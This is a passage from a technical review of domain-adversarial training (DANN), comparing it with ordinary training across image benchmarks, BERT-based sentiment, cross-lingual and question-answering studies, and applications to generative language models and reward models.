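Training can reduce the source errors and ε, but it has no data for estimating γ. If the unseen domain is a mixture of the sources, γ is zero. This condition is demanding for the raw text, since no mixture of book, DVD and electronics reviews contains complaints about countertops. It is more plausible for features, which might represent a pleased kitchen customer and a pleased reader in the same way. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) makes a similar assumption and argues that without it, there is no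 guarantee for an arbitrary unseen domain.

Sicilia and colleagues relax the condition slightly by showing that M doesn't have to be a mixture, provided its average divergence from the sources is at most ε. If one source is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and another between 2 and 4, a distribution spread evenly between 1 and 3 qualifies, although no mixture of the sources produces it. Diverse sources therefore cover more unseen domains.

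This creates a conflict, because DANN makes the sources less diverse. Suppose the task head can use only one yes-or-no feature, which is "yes" for 20% of book reviews, 60% of electronics reviews and 50% of kitchen reviews. A mixture of one quarter books and three quarters electronics matches the kitchen reviews exactly, so γ = 0. The divergence ε is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the two terms add 0.4 to the bound. Now suppose training changes the encoder so that the feature is "yes" for 40% of reviews in both sources, which makes ε zero. If the share for kitchen reviews stays at 50%, γ is 0.2 and the terms add only 0.1. But if that share rises to 90%, γ is 1.0 and the terms add 0.5, more than the original 0.4. Training includes no kitchen reviews, so both losses would be the same in either case.

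Experiments suggest that, at least for images, aligning the source domains often brings unseen domains closer to them too. Albuquerque and colleagues tested their method on PACS, which has seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In most cases, the method reduced the proxy A-distance between the source styles and the unseen style.

On PACS, Sicilia and colleagues found that DANN with AlexNet reached 74.5% accuracy on unseen styles, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on the pooled sources, which researchers call *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). With ResNet-18, the scores were 80.8% and 78.7%. On Office-Home, DANN led by only 0.3 points. The team chose settings without using the unseen domain, but their DANN also had an extra loss based on the entropy of its predictions, so the discriminator may not account for all of the gains. To keep the sources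 diverse, they then altered half of the training images to make their domains easier to recognise. This added 0.6 to 0.9 points on PACS and 0.2 on Office-Home.

The choice of when to stop training can matter more than such gains. With AlexNet on PACS, the method of Albuquerque and colleagues scored 73.5% when they used labels from the unseen style to choose when to stop. It scored 68.8% when they used the loss on held-back source images and 65.6% with source accuracy. With ResNet-18, the difference was only about two points. The method beat ERM by 1.9 points in their main comparison, which used labels from the unseen style to choose when to stop training for both methods.

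### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare domain-generalisation methods under equal conditions. It has seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains
- Rotated MNIST, whose domains are different angles
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, whose domains are mostly visual styles
- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs
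- Terra Incognita, with photographs of wild animals from cameras in different places

For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried each method with 20 random settings per hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets for three ways of choosing the settings. Class-conditional DANN matches the features of each class separately, using the true labels that every training domain has.

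| How the settings were chosen | ERM | DANN | Class-conditional DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Leaving out each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| Labels from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

ERM outscored both versions of DANN under every rule. Most of the larger gap in the middle row comes from the two MNIST datasets, where DANN's scores varied a lot between repetitions. None of the other six methods beat ERM's average by more than one point.

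ERM also beat the best published results of the time on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Rotated MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), stronger image alterations during training, and careful tuning. They acknowledge that earlier methods might improve with the same changes, though DANN still scored below ERM when they applied them to it in their own experiments.

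### Newer image models

These comparisons used older networks. Many researchers now start from a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. In *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn that updating all of such a network's weights can improve it on the training domains while making it worse on others. They update only the small set of weights whose gradients are large in every training domain and vary little between domains. They still describe ERM as a strong baseline.

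In *Unlearning During Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take an approach closer to DANN's. After each pass through the training data, they identify parts of the network that respond differently in different domains and remove the domain-specific features. Adding this step to fifteen existing methods on seven benchmarks raised average accuracy by up to 3.0%. This suggests that removing domain information can still help, but the gain measures only the effect of the added step, not whether DANN beats ERM.

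DANN's ranking in DomainBed may not hold for large pretrained models. In Kaloga and Kodrasi's tests on large pretrained speech encoders, for example, DANN improved performance on some domain shifts and hurt it on others.

### Do averages hide the shifts that suit DANN?

One could object that these benchmarks average over many shifts that DANN wasn't designed for. DANN should work best when the domains differ in appearance, each class makes up the same share of both domains, and unlabelled target data is available. MNIST → MNIST-M meets these conditions, and DANN's gain there was 36 points. DomainBed supplies no target data, so it tests an extension of the method.

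The results do vary a great deal between datasets. These are the DomainBed accuracies when held-back examples from the training domains choose the settings.

| Dataset | ERM | DANN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.7% | +1.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 48.4% | +1.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | −0.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.5% | −0.5 |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.6% | −1.1 |
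| Office-Home | 67.5% | 65.4% | −2.1 |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 38.4% | −2.8 |

DANN also leads on VLCS under the other two selection rules, so its lead there is probably real. On Terra Incognita, DANN leads under only one rule, and ERM is ahead under the other two.

Results on DomainNet give some support to the point about target data. In DomainBed, DANN did worse than ERM on this dataset even when the settings were chosen using labels from the hidden domain. In the test by Sagawa and colleagues, which supplied unlabelled sketches, DANN gained 3.5 points. The comparison is rough because DomainBed averages over six hidden domains and trains on several sources at once.

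The tumour images count against the objection. DANN lost 13.6 points on them, although the shift looks like one that should suit it. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes its colour, and DANN had unlabelled images from the new hospital. Even among the Office-Home pairs that Musgrave and colleagues tested, using target labels to choose the settings, DANN's effect ranged from a gain of 10.5 points (photographs to clip art) to a loss of 1.0 (clip art to product images).

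The objection would be more convincing if its supporters could predict which pairs will benefit. Identifying the successful pairs afterwards requires target labels, just as choosing the best settings does.

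## What happened when it was applied to BERT and similar models?

BERT starts with features learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, so a discriminator has less to improve than it did in the small networks used on reviews in 2015. *Adversarial and Domain-Aware BERT for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports an average accuracy over the twelve pairs of Amazon product types of 80.3% for the original DANN and 88.3% for BERT after ordinary fine-tuning on source reviews.

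Adding a discriminator to BERT is simple. Every input begins with a special marker, and BERT's final vector at that position summarizes the whole text. The task head and the discriminator both read this vector, and a reversal layer reverses the discriminator's gradient before it passes back through all of BERT's layers.

### A gain after extra pretraining

Du and colleagues argued that BERT knows little about how people express opinions, because it learned mostly from encyclopedic text. Given "The ___ is bright", it may fill the gap with "sun", although "screen" would be more likely in a laptop review. They therefore trained BERT further on unlabelled reviews before the adversarial training, using two tasks:

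- BERT filled in blanked-out words in target reviews.
- BERT read two sentences and predicted whether both came from the target domain or one came from another domain.

The second task makes the domain more obvious in the features, which seems to work against the goal. But Du and colleagues reason that a discriminator can only remove differences it can find, and that this task helps it find more complicated ones.

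They then fine-tuned BERT on labelled source reviews, raising the reversal weight on the same schedule that Ganin and colleagues used. The table gives average accuracy over the twelve pairs.

| Starting model | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.25% | 88.56% |
| BERT with extra pretraining | 89.37% | 90.12% |

Most of the gain came from the extra pretraining, which added 1.1 points on its own. The discriminator alone added 0.3 points, or about six reviews in 2,000. After the extra pretraining, the discriminator added 0.75 points and helped on eleven of the twelve pairs, so the two steps may work better together. Du and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, which makes such small differences hard to judge.

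They also left out each pretraining task in turn on the three pairs with books as the target. Removing the word-filling task lowered the full method's score by an average of 0.9 points, and removing the domain task lowered it by 0.7. On electronics → kitchen, the pretraining made little difference until BERT had trained for about 5,000 steps.

### Several sources and an unseen event

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, trained on several labelled domains at once and tested on one whose labels they withheld. They used the Amazon reviews and 5,802 tweets about five news events, with the task of identifying rumours in the tweets. They also trained the discriminator on the test texts without their labels, which should have favoured adaptation.

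The experiments used BERT, which has twelve layers, and DistilBERT, a smaller version with six. The discriminator received features from either the last layer or an earlier one. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for rumours. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the rumours and most of the tweets it flags are rumours.

| Model | Discriminator | Reviews | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
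| DistilBERT | None | 89.5% | 62.3 |
| DistilBERT | Layer 3 | 89.6% | 61.7 |
| DistilBERT | Layer 6 | 89.3% | 61.4 |
| BERT | None | 91.0% | 63.3 |
| BERT | Layer 4 | 90.8% | 62.8 |
| BERT | Layer 12 | 90.6% | 62.5 |

The discriminator improved the average in only one of eight comparisons, by 0.1 points. Results for single events changed much more. On tweets about the Germanwings plane crash, BERT's F1 rose from 68.3 to 71.0 with the discriminator at layer 4 but fell to 62.5 with it at layer 12.

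Wright and Augenstein's two-dimensional plots of DistilBERT's features show that adversarial training changed them slightly for reviews and more clearly for rumours, where they became less spread out. But F1 fell slightly on the 2014 Sydney siege, the event shown in the rumour plot. An engineer would not have seen this decline in the validation scores, because DistilBERT's validation F1 on rumours rose by about a point with the discriminator, while its F1 on the withheld events fell.

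Their explanation is that large pretrained models are already fairly robust across domains. They trained a separate DistilBERT on reviews of each type of product and compared the models' predictions on new reviews. These models agreed much more often than small convolutional networks trained in the same way did, so pretraining seems to lead to similar classifiers whichever domain supplies the labels. Averaging the predictions of several such models raised accuracy on reviews to 90.0%, more than the discriminator achieved. The study later became a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022).

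However, Wright and Augenstein gave the domain loss a weight of only 0.003, a value they took from earlier work on smaller networks. This may partly explain why so little changed, and they don't report results for larger weights.

### A loss on the same reviews

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, tested BERT on the same twelve pairs as Du and colleagues and found that adversarial training made results worse. They also first trained BERT to fill in blanked-out words in target reviews, but without the domain task. They then fine-tuned this model in three ways: on source labels alone, as a DANN, and with their own method, UDALM.

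UDALM keeps the word-filling task going while the model learns from source labels. Its loss is

L = w L_task + (1 − w) L_words

where L_task is the loss on source labels, L_words is the loss on blanked-out words in target reviews, and w is the share of source reviews in each batch, here one ninth. The method has no discriminator, and nothing in the loss asks for the domains to look alike.

| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
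|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 89.9% | 0.7 |
| Word filling, then source labels | 90.8% | 0.7 |
| Word filling, then DANN | 87.7% | 1.5 |
| Word filling, then UDALM | 91.7% | 0.4 |

Adding the discriminator lowered accuracy by 3.1 points compared with fine-tuning the same pretrained model on source labels alone. DANN did worse than source-only training on all twelve pairs, and its standard deviation on DVDs → books was 3.1 points. Karouzos and colleagues tried reversal weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, as well as a rising schedule, and used 0.01. They had to retune the weight whenever they changed the amount of target data.

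They also measured the proxy A-distance for each model's features. DANN reduced the distance, but word filling followed by ordinary fine-tuning reduced it about as much, without any loss designed to do so. UDALM was the most accurate method, yet its distance was close to that of source-only training. Higher target accuracy went with lower source error, not with a smaller distance. DANN brought the domains closer together but increased errors on the source.

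That drop in task performance is surprising at such a low reversal weight. Against a well-trained discriminator, hiding the domain completely would improve the encoder's objective by at most 0.014 (0.01 × 2 ln 2), so training should not raise the task loss by more than that. Something else probably went wrong. Karouzos and colleagues observed the model raising the domain loss by swapping the domain labels, which doesn't hide the domain, and this is a likely cause.

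A working reversal layer should prevent this. However, in the formula that Karouzos and colleagues print, the whole model minimises the task loss minus the weighted domain loss. If their code followed it literally, the discriminator was trained to predict the wrong domain, and the domain loss had no upper limit. The reduced A-distance suggests that the encoder did hide some domain information, so this can't be the full explanation. Still, the result is better evidence that DANN is easy to get wrong with BERT than that a correctly trained DANN lowers the score by three points.

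The study also weakens the evidence for the earlier gain. Karouzos and colleagues got 89.9% from source-only training, almost as high as the 90.1% that Du and colleagues got with their full method. This suggests that a better-tuned baseline would have matched the adversarial method, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different training settings and different amounts of text from each review.

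UDALM also has a practical advantage, because its loss can be used to decide when to stop training without target labels. Stopping when this loss was lowest on validation data gave 91.74% accuracy, compared with 91.30% when using source loss instead and 91.75% after a fixed ten passes through the data.

### Transfer between languages

Adversarial training helped much more when the domains were languages. In *Adversarial Learning with Contextual Embeddings for Zero-resource Cross-lingual Classification and NER*, Keung, Lu and Bhardwaj (2019) used multilingual BERT, which Google pretrained on Wikipedia articles in about 100 languages. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 English news articles, each labelled with one of four topics, and trained a discriminator to tell English articles from unlabelled ones in another language.

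| Test language | Source-only | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| German | 79.8% | 88.1% |
| Spanish | 72.1% | 80.8% |
| French | 73.5% | 85.7% |
| Chinese | 76.0% | 84.7% |

These results are averages of four runs, and Keung and colleagues chose all settings using only English data. They plotted accuracy during training only for German and Japanese, and in both languages it also fluctuated less with the discriminator than without it.

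They used flipped labels, as ADDA does, instead of a reversal layer, and updated the task, the discriminator and the encoder in turn. The learning rate for the encoder's adversarial updates was 1/100 of the task's and 1/2,500 of the discriminator's. The encoder therefore changed slowly in response to the discriminator, so the discriminator had a good chance of keeping up with it.

To see what had changed, Keung and colleagues machine-translated the English articles and compared each article's features with those of its translation. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, rose from 0.73 to 0.94 for French and from 0.69 to 0.91 for Chinese. They suggest that this alignment caused the gains. However, they don't report the similarity between unrelated articles, which may also have risen if training made all the features more alike.

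The benefit mostly disappeared on a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations. F1 rose from 68.6 to 71.9 in German, but it fell from 75.0 to 74.3 in Spanish and hardly changed in Dutch. One possible reason is that this task requires a label for every word, while the discriminator received only the average of the word vectors. An encoder can make the averages match without aligning the vectors of individual words.

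### Question answering

*DomainInv* (Khandelwal, 2023) tested several adaptation methods on questions whose answer is a passage in an accompanying text. The source dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and there were five target datasets. BERT gave exactly the right passage for an average of 37.5% of target questions when trained only on the source, and 40.0% when trained with an ordinary domain discriminator.

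Nearly all of this gain came from two datasets. The score rose from 39.1% to 44.9% on Natural Questions, which contains real users' questions, and from 16.2% to 22.3% on SearchQA, which has unusually long texts. On the other three, the change in score ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9.

Khandelwal's own method averaged 50.5%, close to the 52.9% that BERT reached when trained on 10,000 labelled questions from each target. The method adds the average difference between target and source features to the source features at each layer, so that the model learns to answer source questions that resemble target ones. It then trains the encoder against two answer classifiers, much as MCD does with two task heads, and uses no domain discriminator. The method still averaged 49.6% without this adversarial step. As with sentiment, most of the improvement came from exposing the model to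 target text by means other than adversarial training.

### Hiding language and product type together

Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026), in *RoIt-XMASA*, report gains from adversarial training with newer multilingual models. They collected 36,000 Italian and Romanian reviews of books, films and music, and trained each model to predict one of four star ratings while hiding both the language and the product type. Their objective is

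L = L_rating − λ₁ L_domain − λ₂ L_language

Both weights start at 0.5. Every 100 steps, the training program adjusts them to lower the loss on labelled validation reviews, so the engineer doesn't have to tune them by hand.

F1 rose for all three models. It rose from 58.4 to 62.2 for multilingual BERT and from 61.6 to 66.2 for XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on much more text. The pattern across languages was inconsistent. XLM-R gained 5.2 points on Italian and 2.0 on Romanian, while multilingual BERT gained 2.9 on Italian and 6.7 on Romanian. Avram and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

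The experiment also differs from unsupervised adaptation because both the training data and the data used to adjust the weights included rated reviews for every combination of language and product type. The results suggest that the method can improve a classifier on domains it has labels for, but they don't show that the improvement carries over to a domain without labels.

It is also unclear whether the models learned to remove domain and language information from their features. Avram and colleagues reverse the sign of the domain and language losses instead of the gradient, so their discriminators may also have learned to give wrong answers. The published results cover only rating prediction. Testing whether a new classifier can predict domain and language from the frozen features would help settle the question.

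### When adversarial methods collapse

*Learning Beyond Domains* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial and other methods for generalising to unseen kinds of text. All the methods in the table below used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining. The tasks were classifying sentiment in Amazon reviews, detecting rumours in the same tweets that Wright and Augenstein used, and *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. PDA and EAGLE are adversarial methods, and GenPromptCL is Li and colleagues' own method. Scores are F1 averaged over the labels.

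| Method | Reviews | Rumours | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 91.7 | 40.8 | 27.0 |
| EAGLE | 91.8 | 74.8 | 80.6 |
| TACIT | 90.9 | 37.6 | 79.7 |
| GenPromptCL | 92.0 | 78.2 | 81.7 |

PDA's low scores come from models that give every text the same label. On tweets about the Charlie Hebdo attack, PDA scored 43.81 in all three runs, the score a model gets by always answering "not a rumour". On two of the five kinds of text in the inference task, the average and spread of its scores are consistent with two runs giving every text the same label and one scoring about 78, close to the other methods.

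Li and colleagues blame the collapse on the instability of adversarial training, but their own results don't fully support this. EAGLE is also adversarial and didn't collapse, while TACIT, which isn't adversarial, gave the same answer for every tweet. They ran each competing method with the settings from its original paper, some of which may not have suited these tasks.

On reviews, adversarial training made very little difference. The study's closest equivalent to source-only training, GenPromptCL without its two additions, averaged 91.5. PDA and EAGLE scored 0.2 and 0.3 points higher, but their averages varied by nearly 0.2 points between runs.

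GenPromptCL is meant to hide the domain without a discriminator. It trains the model to predict each text's domain, but uses a randomly chosen wrong domain as the target. With three sources, a model that can't identify the true domain has an average loss of at least ln 3, or 1.10. A model that can identify it can lower the loss to ln 2, or 0.69, by giving the true domain zero probability and the other two equal probability. Training therefore favours features that reveal the domain, so the method's good scores are not evidence that invariance helps.

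### What separates the gains from the losses

The large gains between languages came under favourable conditions. An English article and its French translation have the same topic, and the dataset has equal numbers of articles on each topic, so hiding the language doesn't force the model to misclassify any articles. Multilingual BERT also classified between 72% and 80% of the articles in the table correctly before adaptation. Most of these articles probably started closer to English articles on the right topic than to those on a wrong one, so the discriminator could complete the alignment begun in pretraining.

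Rumour detection is a worse fit for domain-adversarial training because the proportion of rumours varies between events. About 53% of the tweets about the 2014 shooting in Ottawa are rumours, but only 22% of those about Charlie Hebdo. If the features had the same distribution for both events, the error rates on the two would have to add up to at least 31%. Wright and Augenstein probably gave the adversarial loss too small a weight to bring the distributions that close together, but a larger weight would have increased the risk of such errors.

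Amazon reviews have balanced labels, so they avoid this problem, but BERT already classifies about 90% of them correctly. That leaves little room for improvement, so the details of training can affect accuracy more than hiding the domain does. Adding the discriminator after extra pretraining raised accuracy by 0.75 points for Du and colleagues and lowered it by 3.1 points for Karouzos and colleagues, although both used the same size of BERT. Updating the encoder slowly may have helped Keung and colleagues avoid such losses, but they did not test its effect separately.

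Low source-only accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain either. BERT answered only 39% of questions exactly right on both Natural Questions and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Adding the discriminator raised the score by nearly six points on Natural Questions but lowered it slightly on NewsQA.

A fair test also has to compare the discriminator with other uses of the same unlabelled text. In both studies that made this comparison on reviews, training the model to fill in blanked-out words helped more than adding a discriminator. Keung and colleagues did not try this training on their foreign-language articles, so they might have achieved some of their gains without adversarial training.

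## How can it be attached to a large generative language model?

In BERT, the discriminator can use the vector of the special first marker, which summarises the whole text. A generative decoder model has no such vector at the start. It processes text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the token there (a word or word fragment) and the tokens before it. An engineer therefore has to choose which vectors represent the text and which weights to change to hide its domain, while preserving the model's ability to write.

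### Which vectors the discriminator reads

*Last-token pooling* uses the vector at the final position, the only one that depends on the whole text. *Mean pooling* averages the vectors at all T positions:

h_last = h_T
h_mean = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)/T

A task head can take either the mean-pooled vector or the last token's vector as input. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared the two on Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA. On a task with five classes, mean pooling had an F1 of 86.4 and last-token pooling 85.3. On a task with 14 labels, mean pooling scored 85.1 and last-token pooling 86.6. Using the vector of a BERT-style marker at the start of the text did barely better than chance on the first task, as expected, because that vector can't depend on anything after it.

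Where the discriminator is attached matters more when the aim is to hide something. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital stays while hiding the patient's recorded race. They used the same method as a DANN, with a gradient reversal layer and LoRA, but with race in place of domain. The discriminator read the final-layer vector of the last prompt token, just before the summary begins. A new linear probe then identified race from that vector with 20.3% accuracy, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common groups. However, a linear probe on the mean of the same layer's vectors still reached about 32%. Attaching the discriminator to the mean instead hardly helped, as a probe still reached 30.8% on the best version.

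Even the success on the last token was small. After ordinary fine-tuning, the probe's accuracy was only 23.0%, so there were three points to remove.

Leftover information at other positions may be harmless if a classifier reads only the last vector. But a generative model draws on the vectors of all earlier tokens to produce each new one, so information hidden in one vector is still available from the others. A separate classifier identified race from the generated summaries 29.9% of the time, about as often as from the human-written ones (29.8%).

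The engineer also has to choose which layer the discriminator reads, because the reversed gradient reaches only that layer and the ones below it. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared three layers of Llama 3 8B, but instead of a discriminator they used a contrastive loss that pulls translations together. They fine-tuned the model in five languages to pick out details such as dates from spoken-style requests, then tested it on fifteen others. F1 on the new languages was 60.2 without alignment, 58.0 with alignment at layer 8, 61.7 at layer 16 and 62.0 at layer 32, the last. The gains were more even across languages at layer 16, where the loss also aligned several earlier layers, while at layer 32 it changed little besides that layer. A discriminator might behave differently, but the poor result at layer 8 is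 a reason not to attach one very low in the network.

### Domain information that the model needs

Discarding information about the input's language is safe for a topic classifier, but it may cause a chatbot to answer a Korean question in English.

In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for an earlier method that shifts a model's internal vectors towards those for English. On a reading-comprehension test, the method reduced the share of questions that Qwen3 4B answered in the right language from 90.1% to 75.8%.

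The paper's own method, CAROT, uses LEACE to split each token's vector into a part that linearly predicts the language and a remainder. It moves the remainder towards the matching tokens of an English translation, then adds the language part back. With CAROT, 89.5% of answers on the same test were in the right language. On a test of factual recall, it raised Qwen3's accuracy from 56.8% to 68.0%. On another test, however, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers in the right language fell from 77.9% to 72.7%.

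CAROT has no discriminator, but an adversarial method could borrow its idea by training only part of each vector to hide the domain. The problem is smaller for models that output a score or label, and one of the two main attempts described below uses such a model.

### Which weights receive the reversed gradient

Full fine-tuning places the fewest limits on how the encoder can remove domain information, but it also lets the reversed gradient damage anything the model learned in pretraining. LoRA restricts how the weights can change. Liu and colleagues suggest this restriction may be one reason they could not remove information about race from the mean-pooled vector, where that information comes from many tokens.

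A large reversal weight λ can badly degrade a model's output even with LoRA. Liu and colleagues scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the same order. After 2,000 training steps, the score was 14.9 without the reversed gradient, 14.3 with λ = 0.02 and 7.2 with λ = 0.5. The larger weight didn't hide race any better from a linear probe, which reached 22.8% with λ = 0.5 and 22.7% with λ = 0.02.

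Their best result, the 20.3% above, came from stopping the λ = 0.02 run after 1,200 steps. They found that point by training probes on saved versions of the model. An engineer can do the same with probes that predict the domain, which need no target labels because the domain of every text is known. These probes measure how hard it is to predict the domain from the model's representations, but not whether accuracy on the target domain has improved.

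A third option is to freeze the whole model and train only a *soft prompt*, a short series of learned vectors placed before the input like extra words. *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2026) uses a reversed gradient to train such a prompt for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions of the possible classes. An existing method, CoOp, learns 16 vectors to place before each class name. Khoee and colleagues process each training image twice, first using class names such as "dog" with an ordinary gradient, then domain names such as "sketch" with a reversed gradient.

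On a dataset with four visual styles, CoOp averaged 82.3% accuracy on a style left out of training. Accuracy rose to 83.5% when all 16 vectors received both gradients, and to 84.5% when half received only the ordinary gradient and half only the reversed one. The method doesn't change the image encoder, so the image features contain as much information about style as before. The gain must therefore come from better text descriptions rather than from domain-invariant image features. A soft prompt in a decoder language model could do more, because it affects the vectors of all later tokens.

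### Batches and the cost of target text

The published methods combine source and target text in different ways:

- Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, mostly put four source examples and four target examples in each batch.
- Liu and colleagues pair each ordinary training batch with a separate one for the discriminator. This lets them balance the groups that the discriminator sees without discarding any summaries from the main task.
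- Liu and Niehues alternate between task batches and alignment batches, which they say doubles the cost of training.

A model can process target text faster than it can generate it, because it reads all the tokens of a prompt in one pass. Liu and colleagues reduce the processing further by leaving the summary out of the discriminator's batches and cutting each prompt to 1,024 tokens. The extra pass still takes time. Yamamoto and colleagues measured 28 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 8B to read a question in Spanish, and 54 milliseconds when it also had to read an English translation and align the two. Training also requires computing gradients for the target text and keeping the intermediate results in memory.

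Limited memory leads to small batches. Ganin and colleagues trained their image networks on 64 examples from each domain at a time, while most of Wu and Choudhury's experiments used four. With so few examples, chance differences between them can easily be larger than the real difference between the domains.

### Shortcuts based on length and format

If every source text has fewer than 100 words and every target text has more than 200, a discriminator can identify the domain perfectly from length alone. Learning other differences, such as vocabulary or style, would then barely reduce its loss, so the encoder gets little training in hiding them. A sigmoid discriminator this accurate also passes almost no gradient back to the encoder, as an earlier section explained.

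How well length distinguishes two kinds of text can vary greatly between collections. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used probes to separate plausible claims about research methods from specious ones. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. A probe given only the length of the text had an AUC of 0.94 in one subject area and 0.49 in another. After the direction that predicts length was removed from the features, the full probe still had an AUC of 0.79 on new subject areas, so it had learned more than length. An engineer could use the same check to see whether a domain discriminator has learned more than length.

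Formatting is another shortcut. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two text datasets filtered from the same web crawl. The model was right 87.4% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting lowered the model's accuracy to 72.4%. Having GPT-4o mini rewrite the texts with as little formatting as possible lowered it to 66.0%. Cleaning the data therefore removes part of the shortcut, but even very similar sources still differ in other ways.

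If a language model wrote the texts in only one of the domains, the discriminator may simply learn to recognise that model's style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers could identify which model had written a response even when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of plain text.

The most harmful shortcuts also predict the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 18 datasets of prompts for training detectors of attacks on chatbots. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors with 89% accuracy. Six of the main datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. Removing all information about the dataset from the features would therefore also remove much of what the detector needs.

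### DIAL: a reward model for a new domain

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on pairs of responses for which people have chosen the one they prefer. They then use its scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Collecting preferences is expensive, so it would be useful if a reward model trained on English preferences also worked in Korean.

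Wu and Choudhury build their method, DIAL, on Gemma-2b, a small decoder model. They replace its output layer with two heads, a linear reward head and a critic with two hidden layers. Both heads take the model's vector for the prompt and response as input. Training updates the heads and a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

The *preference loss* uses labelled source pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response to prompt x and y⁻ is the rejected one:

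L_pref = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the reward and σ turns the difference into the probability that y⁺ is better. If the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores them the other way round, it is 1.31. (The paper's formula leaves out the minus sign, but its pseudocode includes it.)

The *domain loss* is the critic's average score on source examples minus its average score on target examples:

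L_dom = E_S[c(x, y)] − E_T[c(x, y)]

DIAL uses a critic c to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features, as in the method of Shen and colleagues. The critic learns to increase this estimate, and the language model learns to reduce it. The domain loss has a weight of 0.01. DIAL updates the critic three times with the language model frozen, then updates the language model with the critic frozen, rather than using a gradient reversal layer. Easley and Farquhar also preferred alternating phases to gradient reversal in language models.

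Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer. In the table, "text prediction" means training on source preferences while also learning to predict the next word of target texts. This is a version of UDALM for decoder models. The last column shows results for a reward model trained on target preferences, which were not available to the other methods. The figures are averages over languages, forums or samples, and over three training runs.

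| Transfer | Source-only | Text prediction | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal → informal posts | 67.1% | 64.7% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples → full dataset | 84.5% | 73.3% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short arguments → long essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

**Languages.** The data came from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations. Each example was a question with two answers, one of which users preferred, and a translation program produced the versions in other languages. DIAL improved on source-only training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language, by 2 to 8 points. It scored one point lower on simple explanations in Chinese, where source-only training was already as good as training on target labels. On average, DIAL matched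 training on target labels, but a model trained on both English and target labels did better, at 67.9%.

For informal posts, the target was the original Reddit text, and the source was a version that a larger Gemma model had rewritten in formal English. DIAL closed more than half the gap between source-only training and training on target labels.

The source was ten labelled examples from a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, and the target was 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset. Accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 96.5%, depending on the choice of labelled examples. There was no real domain shift, so the result shows that DIAL can make good use of unlabelled data when labels are scarce.

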